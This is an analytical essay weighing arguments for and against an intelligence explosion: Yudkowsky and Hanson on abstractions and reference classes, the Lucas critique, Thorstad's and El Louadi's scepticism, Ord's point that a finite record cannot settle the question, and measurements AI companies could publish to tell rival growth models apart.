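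In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky asked how people know which features to keep in an abstraction. Hanson had written that a hammer's volume and mass determine how awkward it is to carry in a toolkit, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and would be very awkward to carry. We know this because we can picture trying to fit it into the box, so we are using our understanding of cause and effect to decide which features matter. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of AI, and that anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category has already made most of the argument by choosing that category.

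Yudkowsky also compared two ways to predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock. We could notice that other people who drank it died, or we could know that coniine, a chemical in hemlock, blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. The second way would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock, so it can in principle predict something new. His main example was the origin of life. Nothing before the first self-copying molecule resembled it, but its atoms behaved as atoms always had. Yudkowsky admitted that even if he had been there to watch, he might not have foreseen what the molecule would lead to. So a causal model may be possible in principle even if nobody making the forecast can build it.

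### Several explanations of one trend

Yudkowsky's strongest argument, in *Underconstrained Abstractions*, is that several explanations often fit the past equally well. In his example, Moore's Law, computing power might have grown with time, investment, or the amount of thinking researchers did. All three increased together, so we can't tell from the historical curve which explanation is right.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose computing power has always doubled every 24 months, and that AI then makes the researchers faster.

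| What sets the pace | Past doubling time | Researchers 10 times as fast | Researchers 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Researchers' thinking | 24 months | 2.4 months | 0.24 months |
| 18 months of thinking, then 6 months of building | 24 months | 7.8 months | 6.2 months |

Few people would defend the first explanation if someone put it to them, but anyone who simply extends the old curve is using it. A forecaster could assign each explanation a probability, as one participant in the debate suggested, but more data of the same kind wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ after seeing data $D$ are

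$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)}$$

If both models fit the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Another 20 years of doublings every 24 months would leave a forecaster as unsure as before, unless the researchers' speed changed.

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about the growth economics that Hanson trusted. One well-known theory treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. If people combine ideas three at a time, $N$ ideas yield

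$$\frac{N!}{3!\,(N-3)!}$$

combinations, which is 161,700 for 100 ideas and about 166 million for 1,000. There are then far more possible ideas than people to explore them, and the number of explorers limits growth. But history tests only that last claim. Any formula that produces a surplus of ideas would fit equally well. Yudkowsky added that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the suggestion that good ideas are unlimited. If AI supplied enough explorers to end the shortage, growth would depend on how many good ideas exist, which is the part of the theory that nobody has tested.

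### The Lucas critique

A trend can become a poor guide to the future when its cause changes, as economists found with inflation and unemployment. In several countries after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some governments concluded that they could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such patterns depend on what people expect, so they can break when a government tries to exploit them. By then, workers who expected prices to rise were demanding higher wages, and inflation and unemployment were rising together. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model how the people who produce a pattern would respond to a new policy.

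Yudkowsky applied the critique to AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His summary of that paper, *New report*, lists the evolution of the human brain, Moore's Law and the improvement of chess programs among the evidence people argue over. Natural selection produced the first trend, and researchers with ordinary human brains produced the other two. If faster-thinking AI systems take over the research, the trends that human researchers produced might not continue at their old rate.

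One reply is that the researchers behind Moore's Law kept getting better software, instruments and training, even though their genes hardly changed, so the historical curve already includes some of the benefit of better-equipped researchers. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because engineers with better software still think at the same speed.

The critique also leaves open whether a trend will speed up or slow down. Faster researchers might speed it up, or they might use up the easy discoveries and then have to wait for chips. The critique applies to models of an intelligence explosion as well. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power into a single quantity, research effort, so that they can use data from the human era to predict what AI labour will do. That assumes a unit of effort from an AI system has the same effect on discovery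 as a unit from a person. They also calculate the returns to research by assuming steady growth, which they don't expect to hold if AI greatly accelerates growth.

### Causal stories are easy to invent

Hanson accepted that AI might break old trends, but he thought it "way too easy" to generate new theories about mechanisms, and that distant, unfamiliar subjects are the worst place to try them out. In *Test Near, Apply Far* he imagined an astronomer who explains the huge voids between galaxies by proposing a new kind of matter. He argued that the astronomer should first find or make some of it nearby. Similarly, someone with a theory of how Einstein had insights should first check it on ordinary insights, which are far more common.

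Yudkowsky asked how Hanson's rule of relying on tested ideas would have worked just before human intelligence appeared, using only ideas that could have been tested by then. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers would have had too little evidence to forecast well. He didn't regard the rule as absolute, only as a reason for less confidence in untested ideas. Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions could be added to a tested idea before it counted as untested. Hanson had himself adapted a standard growth model to cheap machine workers, but the model treated labour as one quantity and did not separately account for minds that think faster, which Yudkowsky considered the most important thing.

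Forbidding some outcomes in advance is one way to discipline a new theory, and Yudkowsky did so. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he wrote that, by his analysis, none of these should happen:

- a crude self-modifying AI improves itself from stupidity up to the level of a very clever person, then stops;
- programmers push an AI past the level of a very clever person, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion;
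- many specialised AIs, none better than a person overall, trade skills and grow rapidly together as an economy.

He said programmers might improve an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him.

By that standard Yudkowsky's record is mixed. Researchers have improved language models fairly smoothly, which he thought unlikely. But he was right to doubt that AI would consist of narrow specialists, since one model can now write software, prove theorems and answer questions about medicine. The second forbidden outcome is the most interesting, because AI has already surpassed very clever people in parts of mathematics without an explosion. This doesn't yet refute him, because he was writing about minds that can do everything people do. He would be refuted if AI became better than people at AI research and then kept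 improving at a steady rate for years.

Hanson's rule and Yudkowsky's method are easier to combine than their debate suggests. Nobody can test a complete intelligence explosion on existing cases, but people can test its steps, such as how much a better model speeds up an experiment or how much a better algorithm improves a model. Nobody has tested how those steps would change if AI became much more capable than any system measured so far.

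### Choosing a reference class

Forecasting from similar past cases, called the outside view, often works well. For example, the time other people's kitchens took is usually a better guide to how long a new kitchen will take than the sum of the planned steps. But every event belongs to many classes of past cases, and different classes can lead to opposite forecasts.

One possible reference class is technologies that improve exponentially. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers Moore's Law the best historical comparison for machine intelligence. Computing power grew by about 60 per cent a year for decades, about ten-billion-fold in total, without fundamentally changing human existence. At the same rate, another 30 years would bring a further millionfold increase. The comparison suggests that this would matter a great deal but would not be an explosion. Exponential growth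 alone does not imply an explosion, since a savings account at 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially.

Suppose the reference class is changes in what drives the world economy. Another speed-up of at least 60-fold, like those that farming and industry brought, would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to a few months at most. Hanson summarises an early version of this forecast, from 1998, in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*. In that version, people's impatience limits how much they invest while the economy is in its slow mode, but only the world's wealth would limit investment in a fast mode. Historical trends suggested a switch in about a century and a half, though Hanson thought a new technology might bring it sooner.

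Both reference classes are reasonable, but one contains only two past events. The choice between them depends on whether AI that does research is another product of the existing process or changes that process. The Princeton forecast ruled out faster-than-exponential growth before it turned to Moore's Law, and its conclusion depends mostly on that earlier step. Models of automated research differ on whether growth would be faster than exponential.

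*The Outside View's Domain*, a philosophical dialogue, suggests that the outside view, which predicts an event from similar past cases, gets less reliable the more the new case differs from them. Someone who has watched many people sleep for eight hours can predict that the next person will too, but should be less sure about a cat. Another speaker objects that every software manager with a late project will then claim it's as different from other projects as a cat is from a person. That is a real danger, and people who forecast an intelligence explosion can be suspected of making the same excuse. For an intelligence explosion, the outside view can give at most a wide range of outcomes, from computing's steady growth to a sixtyfold speed-up, and narrowing that range takes evidence about causes.

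### Thorstad and the burden of proof

David Thorstad objects to the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion, and sets aside whether "general intelligence" means anything definite. Self-improvement would have to keep accelerating through a very large range to make machines vastly more intelligent than people. Few processes do that, so Thorstad thinks people who predict it need unusually strong evidence. He thinks Chalmers and Bostrom, the philosophers who have defended the idea most carefully, do not provide it.

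He gives several positive reasons for doubt. Ideas get harder to find as a field matures. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping Moore's Law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow input can hold back a process even if every other input improves. Chips run into physical limits and rising costs. And exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear improvement at tasks such as playing chess and forecasting the weather.

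The models already include the first two reasons, as the exponent for ideas getting harder to find and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips. Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if AI adds research labour quickly enough. The chess example is weak because the Elo scale is logarithmic. Weather forecasting is a better example. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow by roughly half each day, so each extra day of useful forecast requires measurements about one and a half times as precise. Some research problems may be like this, but nobody has shown that AI research is.

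Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable for the strong version of the hypothesis, in which acceleration continues across many orders of magnitude, because no one has measured anything close to that. It is less damaging to the weaker claim that AI will compress years of progress into months, since one large speed-up would be enough even if growth then slowed. By the same standard, once researchers can measure the feedback, sceptics should give those measurements more weight than a general presumption against accelerating growth, even though the best public estimate currently falls on Thorstad's side of the threshold.

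### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement by a machine. Experiments that attempted it produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. Humans had invented every major new architecture. Performance followed smooth scaling laws, with no sign of a sudden change, and progress was getting more expensive. El Louadi concluded that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

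Most of the sixty years since Good's prediction are weak evidence about whether he was right. He predicted what would happen after someone built a machine that could outdo people at designing machines. Whether he was right or wrong, we would expect no intelligence explosion in 1975 or 2005, so by Bayes' rule those years barely change the odds that he was right. The years in which AI has done a substantial part of AI research are much stronger evidence, but there are only about two of them.

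El Louadi's two main graphs don't support the argument either. The first plots an "observed" fall in error from 2012 to 2025, but El Louadi calculated the line by feeding the growth of training computation into a scaling law. If computation grows as $e^{gt}$ and error falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\log L = \text{constant} - \alpha g t$$

which is a straight line whatever AI systems actually did. A graph made this way can't contain a sudden turn. The second shows annual gains on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But nobody can score above 100 per cent. A model that improves from 44 to 60.1 per cent eliminates 29 per cent of its mistakes, while one that improves from 90 to 93.6 eliminates 36 per cent.

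The claim that there was no acceleration has gone out of date at one company since November 2025. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. The claim that AI makes no real research decisions is also getting weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. They also report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on some optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging.

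El Louadi's central claim still holds. No AI system is known to have improved itself repeatedly without people. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, explain what would count. They write each round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

where $X$ is whatever is being improved, $\Phi$ is the feedback about how well it works, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the "improver" that proposes, tests and selects changes. If $\mathcal{I}$ stays the same, $X$ may get better for many rounds without any recursion in this sense. A rising benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a system has become better at producing further improvements.

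El Louadi also argues that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the power of a few large companies. That may be true, but it is irrelevant to whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

### Whether organisations set the pace

People who hold a more moderate position, close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", can accept that AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. They expect the speed of its effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable AI is.

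The record so far fits this well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Politics can also slow things down. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

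However, this is mainly a forecast about effects on society, and a rapid increase in AI's abilities could come first. Organisational change may be fastest in the few firms where the feedback loop runs. A hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system, whereas an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it finishes training. Cunningham and colleagues report that at OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI coding tools grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

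If the loop needs customers' money to pay for chips, hospitals and offices that take years to change would slow AI progress as well as its effects. They would not slow progress if better software can sustain the acceleration on existing chips.

### What a finite record can't show

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and measured the feedback perfectly for ten years, they couldn't prove whether growth would reach infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord draws this conclusion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* from the integral that determines the answer, which runs from today's capability to infinity. Any range that people have measured adds only a finite amount to the integral, so whether the total is finite depends on the range they haven't measured.

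For example, suppose capability $A$ starts at 1 and grows at a rate of $A^{1.2}$ per year. It reaches 1,000 after about 3.7 years, and anyone who measures the elasticity during that time gets 1.2. If the formula continues to hold, $A$ becomes infinite at the end of the fifth year. If the percentage growth rate instead stops rising when $A$ reaches 1,000, capability doubles about every nine weeks from then on and reaches about 148,000 by the same date. The measurements are identical in both cases until $A$ reaches 1,000.

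Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and rule out an explosion too early. With an elasticity of 0.8, the same thousandfold improvement takes about 15 years, and growth seems to be fading. If the elasticity then rises to 1.2, perhaps because AI takes over the last part of the research that people had to do, capability becomes infinite about 20 years later.

Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Many people would see a singularity coming. But if the pattern continues, with time $t$ in months, the measure grows roughly as

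$$e^{0.05t^2}$$

which is faster than exponential and still finite on every date.

A measured elasticity above 1 is therefore limited evidence of continuing acceleration. Ord suggests also watching how the elasticity changes, and how quickly and how far companies can shorten the time between generations of AI. Even this may not help near the threshold, because small differences in the elasticity lead to very different outcomes and measurements of intelligence are rough.

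This result is less of a problem for this report's definition of an intelligence explosion, because people could observe years' worth of progress happening in months, regardless of what happened later.

### Observations that would tell the models apart

Observations are useful when rival models predict them differently. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could collect, most of which the companies could publish without revealing their methods.

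The most direct measure is how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. The estimate of 9 per cent per index point comes from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and engineers' reports of a fourfold benefit ($1.09^{16} \approx 4$). To reach the 15 per cent threshold, the benefit over those 16 points would have to be more than ninefold. A company could randomly give some teams a newer model and compare how much teams with and without it contribute to the next model. If the gain per point rises from one release to the next and passes 15 per cent, the case for self-sustaining acceleration becomes much stronger. If it stays near 9 per cent, that case gets weaker even if benchmark scores keep rising.

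Another useful observation would be how well researchers can substitute for chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Under the formula used earlier for combining labour and chips, twice the researchers on the same chips produce 47 per cent more research effort if the two are good substitutes ($\sigma = 2.58$) and 33 per cent more if they are complements ($\sigma = 0.5$). A manager could hardly tell those apart, so asking about a larger change would be more informative. Ten times the researchers would produce 4.6 times the research effort in the first case and 1.8 times in the second. Companies could test how substitutable the two are by giving different teams different amounts of AI labour and experimental computing.

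Companies could also publish how efficient their new algorithms are at several model sizes. A chip shortage would probably stop the loop if the improvements that AI finds save computation only in the largest training runs, but it might not if they also work on small models.

To test whether AI systems are getting better at improving AI, researchers could give an older and a newer system the same starting model, chips and number of weeks, then compare how much each improves the model. This would avoid the common mistake of crediting a company's latest AI with gains that came from a better starting model. It would also help if companies published the share of their technical advances that AI made, with faster code counted separately from new training methods. If AI made a large share of the advances in faster code but almost none in training methods, that would suggest a temporary speedup that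 ends when tasks with checkable results, such as speeding up code, run out.

Ord wants companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If these times fall from months to weeks while each new model improves on the last by as much as before, people will have much less time to respond. If the times stop falling, growth can still be fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

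We would learn more from an interruption in the supply of chips than from any of these figures. While chips, staff, spending and AI all grow together, their effects are hard to separate, as with Moore's Law. If a company's computing stopped growing for a year and its progress kept speeding up, the most likely cause would be better software. If its progress slowed at once, the earlier acceleration must have depended heavily on new hardware.

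None of this would give much warning of the jump Byrnes expects, because the jump would come from an algorithm the large companies aren't using. The sign to look for would be a small system that learns an unfamiliar job from a few hours of practice, on hardware an ordinary person could buy.
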